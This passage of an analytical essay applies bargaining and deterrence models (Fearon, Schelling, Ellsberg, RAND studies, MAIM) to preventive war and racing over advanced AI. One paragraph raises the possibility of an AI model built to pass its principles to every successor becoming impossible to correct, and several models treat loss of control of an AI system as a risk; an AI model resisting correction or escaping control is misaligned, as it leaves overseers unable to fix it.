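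The rival's decision resembles the one in a crisis, where each side has to judge how likely the other is to strike. Let q be the probability that a state is secretly arming, L what its rival would lose if the state succeeded, and W what the rival would lose by fighting a war that would certainly stop it. The rival gains from attacking when q is greater than W/L. If L is 50 and W is 20, it attacks when q is above 40%. If a new weapon reduces W to 5, it attacks when q is above 10%, even if the target is almost 90% likely to be innocent. Debs and Monteiro likewise found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. They illustrated their argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which the invaders found no active nuclear weapons programme.

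AI should be easier to hide than a reactor in some ways and harder in others. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether it is training a model for commercial or military use, and new algorithms leave even less visible evidence.

How much secrecy matters depends on the pace of change. If a state's chance of victory rises by three percentage points a year and its rival's intelligence is two years out of date, six points of the shift are hidden. In the example where war destroys 20% of the prize, a shift of 25 points is needed to make preventive war worthwhile. A state that progresses gradually therefore gains little from secrecy, at least if its rival checks on it every year or two. If capability were doubling every two months, the same two-year gap would hide an increase of about 4,000 times.

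### Which beliefs are most dangerous

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They examined three scenarios and judged that war was unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions.

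*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) summarizes a four-part framework developed by others. A leader considering an attack would ask how the balance of power is going to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Conflict here includes both war and extreme demands by a rival that has become stronger.

The formal models cover the first and third of these questions fairly well. For the other two, they mostly assume that war always settles the dispute and that the rising state always uses its advantage. Real governments would be unsure of both. In the decades before 1914, British leaders did not fight to stop the United States from overtaking Britain, partly because they did not expect the Americans to use their strength against Britain's vital interests.

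Clark reports that the most dangerous combination of beliefs in the RAND study is that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that the first state's lead will last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, leaders are more likely to think they can catch up, and the pressure to attack falls. Krainin's model implies something similar, because a rival that expects to catch up does not expect the shift in power to persist, so even a large shift gives it less reason to fight.

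The finding about monopolies is harder to explain with the model. Suppose that a state with AGI has a 90% chance of winning a war, which will drop to 50% when its rival catches up. Suppose instead that two equal states expect one of them to reach AGI and gain a 90% chance of winning. The shift is 40 percentage points in both cases, so very patient states would have about the same reason to fight. The monopolist is more likely to attack only if war would harm it less or be more likely to succeed, perhaps because AGI had given it better defences. It might have neither advantage against a rival with a secure nuclear arsenal.

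Historical cases provide little evidence for either side of this comparison. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its atomic monopoly in the 1940s. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In both cases the United States let a rival catch up, but AGI could give the leader a far greater advantage than a few dozen bombs did.

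Karl Mueller, another RAND researcher, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' expectations about AGI will affect stability more than the actual rate of progress. He points out that China might not want to attack an American lead. It could let American companies do the expensive research, copy the results, and rely on putting them to better use. A successful attack on those companies would then destroy the research China hoped to copy.

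Fearon does not think AI will let a state escape nuclear retaliation, so he sees no case for preventive attack. He argues that anyone who assumes AI could do whatever the laws of physics allow would have to conclude that the only rational policy was to destroy all work on it everywhere, at once.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that explaining to governments how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack, but that keeping them uninformed seems irresponsible. Leaders can take AI seriously without believing that a lead in it will be sudden, permanent and decisive, which partly resolves the dilemma. Telling them about AI adoption and nuclear deterrence may matter as much as telling them about the models.

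States can also make preventive attacks less effective. If AGI depends on enormous data centres, states can disperse and harden them and keep spare capacity in case some are lost, as the RAND study recommends. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy centred on resilience, which aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI instead of winning the race. But Mueller notes that a state has to pay for protection in advance, and that an enemy can choose to attack whichever weak points remain. Some attacks on AI projects, especially cyberattacks, may also be so cheap that even a small chance of success would tempt an attacker.

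RAND lists preventive war as one of six ways AI could contribute to a major war, but says in the heading that AI "probably won't" do so. Preventive war also seems unlikely under the formal models, at least for nuclear powers. It would become more likely if a government came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that its deterrent was about to fail.

### Can a stronger state promise restraint?

An obvious remedy for the commitment problem is to make promises more believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance in place of threats of preventive war. Patell and Guest (2026) give the most detailed treatment in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival.

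A rival may doubt a state's promises for two reasons. First, a promise that is a serious burden today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, intentions change. A new president may take office, or the same one may become more ambitious as domination starts to look possible. Even a rival that fully trusted the current American government would have reason to worry about a later one.

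Many of the usual ways of signalling good intentions fail because an aggressive government would be willing to use them too. Suppose the United States spent a large sum simply to show that it was peaceful. An aggressive government would spend at least as much as a restrained one, since it has more to gain from reaching dominance without being attacked first. An adversary would therefore learn very little from the spending.

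A public promise is more credible, because breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little power to punish a state that had outgrown them all. Patell and Guest think such a state would still have some reason to keep its promise, since its government may prefer being admired to being feared, but probably not enough for a rival to trust it.

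One proposal is to combine several modest measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI models should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and regular diplomacy could give adversaries new evidence that American aims had not changed. The Department of Defense could let more members of Congress see its most secret AI weapons programmes, but if it announced rules for such weapons, adversaries might conclude that the weapons were nearly ready.

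Congress could demand a say before the United States strikes first. Such a law would need careful drafting, because older proposals were written for ordinary wars. A 2014 bill covered combat operations by members of the armed forces if the operations lasted, or the president expected them to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might be over in a day and involve no soldiers. Some exceptions for covert operations could also keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

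More ambitious schemes would impose a material penalty for breaking the promise. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike a payment made only for show, this deposit would be worth more to a restrained government than to an aggressive one, because a restrained government would expect to keep it.

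The deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh world domination, and its value might not grow as fast as the economy. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, chips that had been worth 10% of it would be worth only 1%, unless the United States kept adding to them. The United States might also try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to strike the host and the rival together, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

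The strongest promise would be one that the United States could not break. In theory, it could build AI models that refuse to help attack other countries, or weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would also need proof that no secret model without these limits existed. A model used for ordinary research on materials or medicines could also unintentionally help invent the parts of a new weapon. And a model designed to pass its principles on to every successor might be impossible to correct if those principles proved wrong.

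Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably not fully reassure an adversary that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to abuse it, but real adversaries will be less sure. Suppose China's leaders see a 30% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The combined risk is 6%. Measures that halved the 40% figure would cut the combined risk to 3%, which might be enough to prevent an attack that had looked barely worthwhile.

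The promise may not have to last forever either. If China expected to catch up within five years, it would need to trust American restraint only until then. A host country could hold the chips and return them gradually as the gap closed. The arrangement would be hardest to negotiate if the lead were growing quickly. A government close to dominance would have less reason to hand over its chips, and its rival would have less time to find out whether it intended to do so.

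## Does a small edge make it pay to strike first or to race?

Two states can have a reason to fight even when neither expects to decline, if the first-strike advantage is large. First-strike advantage is how much better a state does in a war if it attacks first than if its enemy does. States can also have a reason to hurry in peacetime if there is a first-mover advantage, which is what a state gains by developing or adopting a technology before its rival.

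AI could increase the advantage of getting a technology first without increasing the advantage of striking first, or the reverse. An army that gets better logistics software before its rival has a first-mover advantage, but the software works about as well in defence as in attack. Knowledge of a hidden flaw in the enemy's radar network favours striking first, because it is most useful in the opening minutes of a war.

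### How going first narrows the bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon compares the problem of first strikes to that of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Rivals who expect to meet again can often keep the peace by threatening to retaliate, but that threat fails here because a dead gunslinger can't carry it out. A state with a second-strike capability differs from the gunslingers because it can still retaliate after being attacked.

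Let p₁ be a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and p₂ its chance if its enemy does. War costs the state c₁ and the enemy c₂, both measured as shares of the prize. The state prefers peace if its share of the prize is more than p₁ − c₁, and the enemy prefers peace if that share is less than p₂ + c₂. Some settlement satisfies both only if

p₁ − p₂ < c₁ + c₂

The left-hand side is the first-strike advantage, measured in chance of victory. Peace remains possible as long as this advantage is smaller than the two sides' combined war costs.

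The table uses the earlier example of a state with a 60% chance of winning a war in which each side's losses from fighting equal 10% of the prize's value. Striking first is assumed to raise the chance of winning by as much as striking second lowers it.

| First-strike advantage | Shares for the first state that both sides prefer to attacking |
|---|---|
| None | 50–70% |
| 4 points | 52–68% |
| 10 points | 55–65% |
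| 16 points | 58–62% |
| 20 points or more | None |

Each point of first-strike advantage takes one point off the bargaining range. A small edge is therefore unlikely to start a war when the current division of the prize is well inside the range, but it can destabilize a peace near the boundary. A state that holds 53% of the prize prefers peace if striking first brings no advantage, but would rather attack if the advantage is ten points.

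Fearon thinks first-strike advantages mostly lead to war indirectly, by leaving less room for a settlement. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he finds none who thought war was unavoidable whatever the diplomats agreed. They had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. But there was so little room for a settlement that a few steps, such as mobilising troops, were enough to commit both sides to war.

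The losses a war would cause matter as much as the size of the edge. If each side would lose more than the whole prize is worth in a nuclear war, their combined losses exceed 200 points. A first-strike advantage cannot exceed 100 points, so no edge is large enough to make striking first worthwhile unless the strike also removes most of the retaliation. In a border war fought mainly with drones, each side might lose only 2% of the prize's value, and then an edge of four points would be enough. AI could make crises more dangerous simply by reducing what each side expects to lose in a limited war.

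Nuclear deterrence may encourage small wars, because leaders who are confident that nobody will use nuclear weapons may feel safer starting one. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. *Revisiting the Stability–Instability Paradox in AI-Enabled Warfare* explores it through fictional scenarios in which faster weapons and weaker human control make escalation more likely. Such scenarios can show how a war might spread, but not how often that would happen.

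### How fear can feed on itself

Fearon's condition describes states that would attack whatever they expected the other to do. Other states would attack only out of fear, when they think the probability of an enemy attack is greater than F/S, where F is the loss from striking first and S is the loss from being struck. If S is 100, that threshold is 90% when F is 90 and 50% when F is 50.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, also allowed for the possibility that peace itself might go badly, for example because the government is losing a limited war or its allies are deserting it:

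critical risk = (cost of striking first − cost of peace) ÷ (cost of being struck − cost of peace)

| Cost of peace | Critical risk if striking first costs 90 | Critical risk if striking first costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 20 | 88% | 38% |
| 40 | 83% | 17% |
| 50 | 80% | 0% |

The best argument that a small edge is safe is probably that it leaves striking first almost as bad as being struck. A government then has good reason to wait, even if the peace is very bad. If striking first halved the damage, the same bad peace would soon make an attack look sensible on slight suspicion that the other side was about to strike.

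Ellsberg used his formula to criticise a proposal to put fixed, unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy most of them in a surprise attack, so they would hardly increase its losses if it struck first. But they would greatly increase its losses if the United States struck first. If the missiles raised Soviet losses from 50 to 52 in the first case and from 60 to 100 in the second, the Soviet critical risk would fall from 83% to 52%. A large force of attack drones parked at a few exposed bases might lower a neighbour's critical risk in the same way.

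Schelling compared the cycle of mutual fear to a "multiplier" on the initial chance of an attack. Suppose each government sees a 5% chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own, and each percentage point of perceived risk makes a government half a point more likely to attack. The original 5% adds 2.5 points, which add another 1.25, and so on until the risk reaches 10%. If each point of perceived risk instead adds m points, the final risk is 5% ÷ (1 − m).

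A small first-strike advantage should keep m low, because few governments will attack on slight suspicion if they gain little by it. As the advantage grows, m rises and the risk increases at an accelerating rate. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the risk from 10% to 12.5%, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 25% to 50%. Gradual improvements in the ability to strike first could therefore have a sudden effect in a crisis.

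Theorists disagree about whether rational governments could fall into this trap. Fearon notes that Robert Powell has argued they could not, and Fearon himself thinks two states that would attack only out of fear should be able to escape it by talking. In the example, there would also be nothing to multiply if the initial 5% were zero. But real governments can rarely rule out a false alarm, a disobedient commander or a reckless leader on the other side. Talking may not help much, since a state planning a surprise attack would offer the same reassurances.

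### Does AI make a first strike more attractive?

The usual reason for thinking that a small edge favors striking first or racing is that AI could make attacks faster. According to GovAI's talk summary, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Horowitz examined how autonomous weapons could affect stability by speeding up operations and reducing human control. In later work, he cites Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, on the attraction of operating at "machine speed". An army that makes decisions faster than its opponent can make its next move before the opponent has responded to the last one.

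Speed helps a surprise attacker only if its attack accelerates more than the defender's response. Suppose the attack destroys 1% of the defender's force each hour and the defender takes ten hours to respond, losing 10% of its force. If AI triples the pace of the attack, the loss rises to 30%, but it stays at 10% if AI also cuts the response time to a third.

An early loss can strongly affect how a battle ends. If one of two equal armies destroyed 10% of the other in a surprise attack, and the two then fought to the end under Lanchester's square law, the attacker would finish with 44% of its own force. If it destroyed 30%, it would finish with 71%. Under the linear law, it would finish with only 10% or 30%, respectively. A surprise attack therefore helps most against an enemy whose forces are easy to see and hit.

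A defender can reduce the attacker's advantage by automating its response, but the software can respond to an attack that never happened. In the multiplier example, suppose automation reduces m from 0.8 to 0.5 because neither side gains as much from surprise. The final risk still falls from 25% to 20% if software errors double the initial risk from 5% to 10%, but it rises to 30% if they triple the initial risk to 15%.

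People do not always catch such errors. Horowitz writes that in 2003, American Patriot missile crews' false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe led to friendly fire. He also describes experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed events it failed to flag and sometimes followed its advice even though their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

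Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest when armed forces are enthusiastic enough about a technology to deploy it but it still has serious reliability problems. Later, people may trust it too little and ignore a good system that could have identified a false alarm. With more experience, their trust should better match the system's reliability. Gradual progress gives armed forces more time to learn, but it could also prolong the period in which they rely on systems that are almost good enough.

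The largest worry is that a conventional war could move too fast for leaders to think about nuclear weapons. Horowitz argues that leaders who fear this might adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance permission to fire. He also gives reasons for doubt. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, armed forces test critical systems strictly, and nuclear plans already allow for a sudden conventional defeat. Such a defeat need not disable a country's nuclear forces, although it might if they shared a command network with conventional ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that governments are unlikely to let machines decide on a nuclear launch, but that machine speed could make human leaders more likely to choose war.

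Speed can also make war less tempting. *Risky Business*, from the nuclear security non-profit NTI, reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can bring faster defeat as well as faster victory. Fearon points out that a technology that makes both total victory and total defeat more likely can widen the bargaining range if states care most about survival. Suppose a government values total victory at 100 and total defeat at −300. An even chance of either is worth −100, so the government would much prefer a stalemate worth zero.

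Cyberattacks are a more plausible source of first-strike advantage because they depend heavily on surprise. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 attack on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. Both opponents were far weaker, so these operations are weak evidence of how cyberattacks would work in a war between great powers. An equal rival might have better defences, or might have broken into American networks itself.

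A state cannot easily use a secret cyber weapon to bargain, because describing the weapon would help the enemy block it. Japan faced a similar problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Its chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately, while the Russians were almost certain that they would win. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct the Russians' belief without revealing plans its chances depended on. A hidden edge can increase the reward for attacking and also prevent the settlement that would make an attack unnecessary.

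There is little evidence for any overall effect. Horowitz says it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. If AI speeds up attack and defence about equally, it will add little to the advantage of striking first. A cyber weapon that works once and without warning could increase that advantage more, though perhaps only in a limited war.

### A race for a single prize

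*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) uses a simple game to describe how states decide in peacetime how fast to develop AI. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. One of them develops AGI first and receives a benefit, A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Both countries incur a shared loss, c, if either accelerates.

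Accelerating is then the better choice whatever the other country does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, so the left-hand side is 16. If c is 10, two countries that both accelerate receive 50 each on average, instead of the 60 each they would receive at the baseline pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

If c is above 16, a country does better at the baseline pace as long as its rival stays there too. But once the rival accelerates, the country can't avoid the shared loss, so it might as well accelerate. Both staying at the baseline pace and both accelerating are therefore stable outcomes, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

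A smoother prize makes the dilemma much easier to escape. If the leader receives 52 and the follower 48, the left-hand side falls from 16 to 0.8, so even a small shared loss makes mutual restraint stable. But mutual racing also remains stable, so two suspicious governments could keep racing for a prize that neither thinks is worth the risk.

### Racing into a shared disaster

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. In this model, two players have to decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces benefits worth V, of which the follower receives a share S. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D:

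leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player's expected loss from disaster is the same whether it leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A player prefers to lead whenever V is above I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π), however bad the disaster would be. Deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players there race to deploy something they expect to make them worse off.

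Suppose deployment costs 10, has an 80% chance of being safe and would otherwise cause damage worth 200 to each player.

| Follower's share of the benefits | Value above which a player prefers to lead | Value above which deployment is worthwhile for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 20% | 21 | 78 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 104 |
| 45% | 125 | 114 |
| 50% | Never | 125 |

If AGI is worth 50 and the follower gets nothing, a player expects to lose 10 by deploying first but 40 if a rival deploys first, so it deploys. It would make the same choice if the disaster were twice as bad. But the "suicide region", where players deploy despite expecting a loss, disappears once the follower's share of AGI's value reaches about 44%.

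Tan suggests that states could sign a treaty to share the winnings. If AI's advantages grow gradually and a follower can copy much of what the leader does, the follower's share might be large even without a treaty. A small military lead would then be a poor reason to deploy an unsafe system.

The model depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy AGI if the player does not. If the follower gets no share, a player that waits loses 40 if the rival deploys and nothing if the rival also waits. The player should therefore wait as long as it thinks the chance of the rival deploying is below 25%. This threshold is again Ellsberg's critical risk, and it does depend on the size of the disaster. If a disaster did 220 in damage instead of 200, the player would lose 14 by deploying first, and the critical risk would rise to about 32%.

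Even with a smoother prize, a player in Tan's model would have a motive to race if it believed its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of success at 80% and the rival's at 60%, going first reduces the expected damage from 80 to 40. That reduction exceeds the cost of 10 even if the AGI brings no other benefit. Two governments could race for this reason alone if each thought itself the more responsible.

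### When a pause is in both states' interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the size of the lead and the value of winning as separate variables. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1 and does as well as the winner if W is 0. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Loss of control harms both states by an amount C.

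When the two states are level and uncertainty about the race is low, the formulas give these results:

| Winner's advantage (W) | C above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | C above which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | Any | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | Any | Any |

If the winner takes everything, the states can sustain a pause only if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the winner's advantage is 0.2, each state prefers to pause whenever the other does, whatever the value of C. The extra chance of winning such a small advantage isn't worth a 15% risk of losing the system.

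A gap between the states can prevent a joint pause. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both choose the same policy, the winner takes everything and C is 2. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, but the follower races because that is its best chance of catching up. If W falls to 0.2, the follower also pauses as long as the leader does. Slow military adoption should reduce W, which Roussel and colleagues define partly by how quickly winning produces a military advantage.

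The chance of winning can rise gradually with a state's lead even when the prize is all or nothing. In this model, uncertainty determines how much a small lead affects the odds. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the first row's figures from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances less.

Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely. However, a pause is not easy in the model, because it requires both governments to agree roughly on the danger. The model also assumes that the race ends when one of them succeeds.

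### A race without a finish line

All three models treat advanced AI as a milestone that somebody reaches first. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a discontinuous change, Tan's game ends with deployment, and the race in Roussel and colleagues' model stops at superintelligence. If military AI instead improves every year, there may be no such milestone.

Suppose one unit of extra effort gives a state a small lead, from which it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. The first unit uses resources worth 5 and the second uses resources worth 15. Each state adds one unit, their efforts cancel out, and both are 5 worse off than if neither had added any. Next year they face the same choice. A state that is ahead has as much reason to add the extra unit as one that is behind. In a contest for a single prize, by contrast, a state far behind may give up and one comfortably ahead may slow down.

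This is how a gradual advantage could keep a race going indefinitely. Because little is at stake in any one year, governments should be less willing to take a large risk. But over twenty years, the costs add up to 100 for each state, and a 1% yearly chance of disaster adds up to about 18%.

Repeated interaction also gives the two states a way to stop racing. Abraham and colleagues cite the standard game theory result that patient players can cooperate if they expect to keep meeting and can punish each other for cheating. In the example, a state that races alone gains 5 a year until its rival notices, and both then lose 5 a year. With a discount factor of 0.96, a state gains overall from cheating only if the cheating stays hidden for about seventeen years.

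*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that repetition made rivalry worse in a game between the United States and China that started from mutual sabotage. "Wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes made it worse still, although accumulating risks to both sides could create conditions for cooperation. The effect of repetition probably depends on whether the rival can undo a cheater's gains. If cheating brings a small gain that the rival can cancel next year, the threat of punishment deters it well. But if the lead compounds, as it might when AI speeds up AI research, the cheater could be too strong to punish by the time its rival responds.

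A gradual advantage therefore weakens the motive to strike first more reliably than it weakens the motive to race. This effect may not last, because the race could slowly make striking first more rewarding. If each year's improvements added half a point to the first-strike advantage, no single year's improvements would give either state much reason to attack or to object, but the 20-point bargaining range in the earlier example would shrink to 10 points after twenty years and disappear after forty.

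## Is there any line to deter a rival from crossing?

A state that wanted to stop such a slow build-up would have to decide which year's improvements to object to. A deterrent threat is a commitment to respond if a rival takes a particular action. The rival has to know which action is meant, and the state making the threat has to know when it has happened. An army crossing a border or a missile attack meets both requirements, but buying another thousand chips probably doesn't.

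### Why some lines hold

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York with nothing arranged beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These answers work only because each person expects the other to think of them. Strategists call such an answer a focal point.

Enemies can settle on limits in the same way. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other. "No gas" stands out as a limit because, as Schelling pointed out, it is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances.

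In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling applied similar reasoning to territory. He argued that if the United States let the Soviet Union take California, it could hardly convince the Soviets that it would fight for Texas. The Mississippi would be a slightly more plausible place to stop them than any other line nearby, presumably because both sides could easily identify a river.

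The same chapter separates deterrence from "compellence", which means making an opponent do something. A state that makes a deterrent threat can wait indefinitely for the opponent to move, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, a definition of how much compliance is enough, and a believable assurance that the opponent will be safe if it complies. If two states have been expanding their AI programmes for years, a threat to make one of them slow down is closer to compellence, because it demands a change in what that state is already doing. "Stop adding chips" would be a fairly clear demand, but "slow down" doesn't specify by how much or for how long.

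### One slice at a time

Salami tactics are advances made in steps that are each too small to provoke a response. Schelling thought a child must have invented them. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up in the water, then wades a little deeper. Before long the parents are telling the child not to swim out of sight.

States do much the same with territory. Since the First World War, they have been about nine times as likely to gain territory by seizing it as by threats, according to a finding by Dan Altman that Richard Maass cites in *Salami Tactics* (2021). Maass's own cases are the American annexation of Florida in the 1810s and Russia's seizures in Georgia and Ukraine two centuries later.

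A victim that sees what is happening may still let it continue. Fearon modelled a rivalry in which each side's current territory determines its chance of winning a future war. In each period, one state takes what it wants, and the other either accepts the new division or fights. The result looks like salami tactics even when both sides reason correctly.

A simple version shows why. Suppose the defender's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, now 50%, and a war would cost it 10% of the territory's total value. A defender that ignored the future would give up 10 points at once, because it could expect only 40% from fighting. A defender that foresees the later slices will give up much less each year:

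slice = (1 − δ) × cost of war

If the discount factor δ is 0.96, the slice is 0.4 points, because the defender discounts the harm from a war by 4% for each year the war is delayed. Foresight makes the slices 25 times smaller but doesn't stop the slicing. After about a century, the defender has almost nothing left to fight with.

Maass finds salami tactics most attractive when retaliation would be very damaging, the gain is hard to reverse, each step costs little, the rival has little fear of further steps, and more gains are available. AI development fits this description rather well. The leading states have nuclear weapons, and discoveries can't be undone. Companies pay for most of the steps, and their government can often say truthfully that a new data centre is for commercial use. Maass is writing about states that encroach on purpose, whereas a company that doubles its computing power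 may not be thinking about China at all, but China faces the same decision about how to respond in both cases.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a system of deterrence for this situation. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Their argument starts with a state whose rival is about to become the only owner of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might use it to neutralise the state's nuclear weapons, or lose control of it. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure the state, so it would sabotage the project before completion. If every major power expects this, no power can count on winning the race, and each has a reason to hold back.

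Despite its name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works differently from nuclear deterrence. A state using MAIM threatens to stop a rival's AI project beforehand rather than to retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't need a second-strike capability. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and argue that it can work even if nobody discovers who carried out the sabotage.

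The proposed responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state would escalate only if the milder responses failed, which would give its rival several chances to back down.

Hendrycks and Khoja admit that without further measures this could easily lead to war. They want governments to explain their escalation ladders in advance, tie them to concrete security interests, and keep talking about which projects they would find intolerable. They also want states to accept inspections and to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a race. This is meant to keep the peace for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also expects such a regime to be temporary,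 because chips and algorithms would probably keep improving.

### Which month's chips?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. They point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, since it can be seen coming and traced to its sender, while AI development has no such event. They ask where China would draw the line if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence.

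Suppose China decided that a tenfold increase in American computing power would be intolerable, and American companies added 5% a month. They would reach that limit in just under four years, with little change from one month to the next. China would have even less reason to object to military applications. For example, a government is unlikely to bomb a data centre because its rival has become better at predicting when tanks need repair.

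Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, had already raised the same objection. As Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war. The three researchers feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, creating "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." The Modern War Institute at West Point also lists "threshold observability" among the limits of the nuclear analogy.

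David Abecassis draws a test for red lines from the objection in *Refining MAIM*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as his own view. A red line is useful only if the rival cannot reach the dangerous outcome without crossing it, and if the state making the threat can monitor it and communicate it clearly.

Hendrycks has proposed forbidding an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. By Schelling's reasoning this line might work, because "no people" sets the threshold at zero. But a laboratory could approach it gradually, letting AI systems do 90% of the research, then 95%, then 99%. As long as a few employees still approved the results, the laboratory would not have crossed the line.

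Abecassis expects AI's help to researchers to grow smoothly. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Such a speedup fits this pattern but falls short of full automation, so it would not cross Hendrycks's line. A worried rival still might not want to wait until research is fully automated.

He also thinks this line is too close to the danger. If full automation led to superintelligence within days or weeks, a rival would have almost no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the gap at months or years, and that inspections could support earlier lines with a wider margin.

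Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states enough leverage to demand the inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot detect without the inspections. It could threaten other targets until its rival let the inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the large concentrations of computing power that frontier AI requires. These are easier to see than a change in how a laboratory does research. But states would then have to give up or delay many harmless uses of advanced AI along with the dangerous ones.

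### Can a vague threat work?

Perhaps deterrence doesn't need an exact line. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be. No rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws that require "reasonable" behaviour also restrain people, although nobody can say exactly where reasonable behaviour ends.

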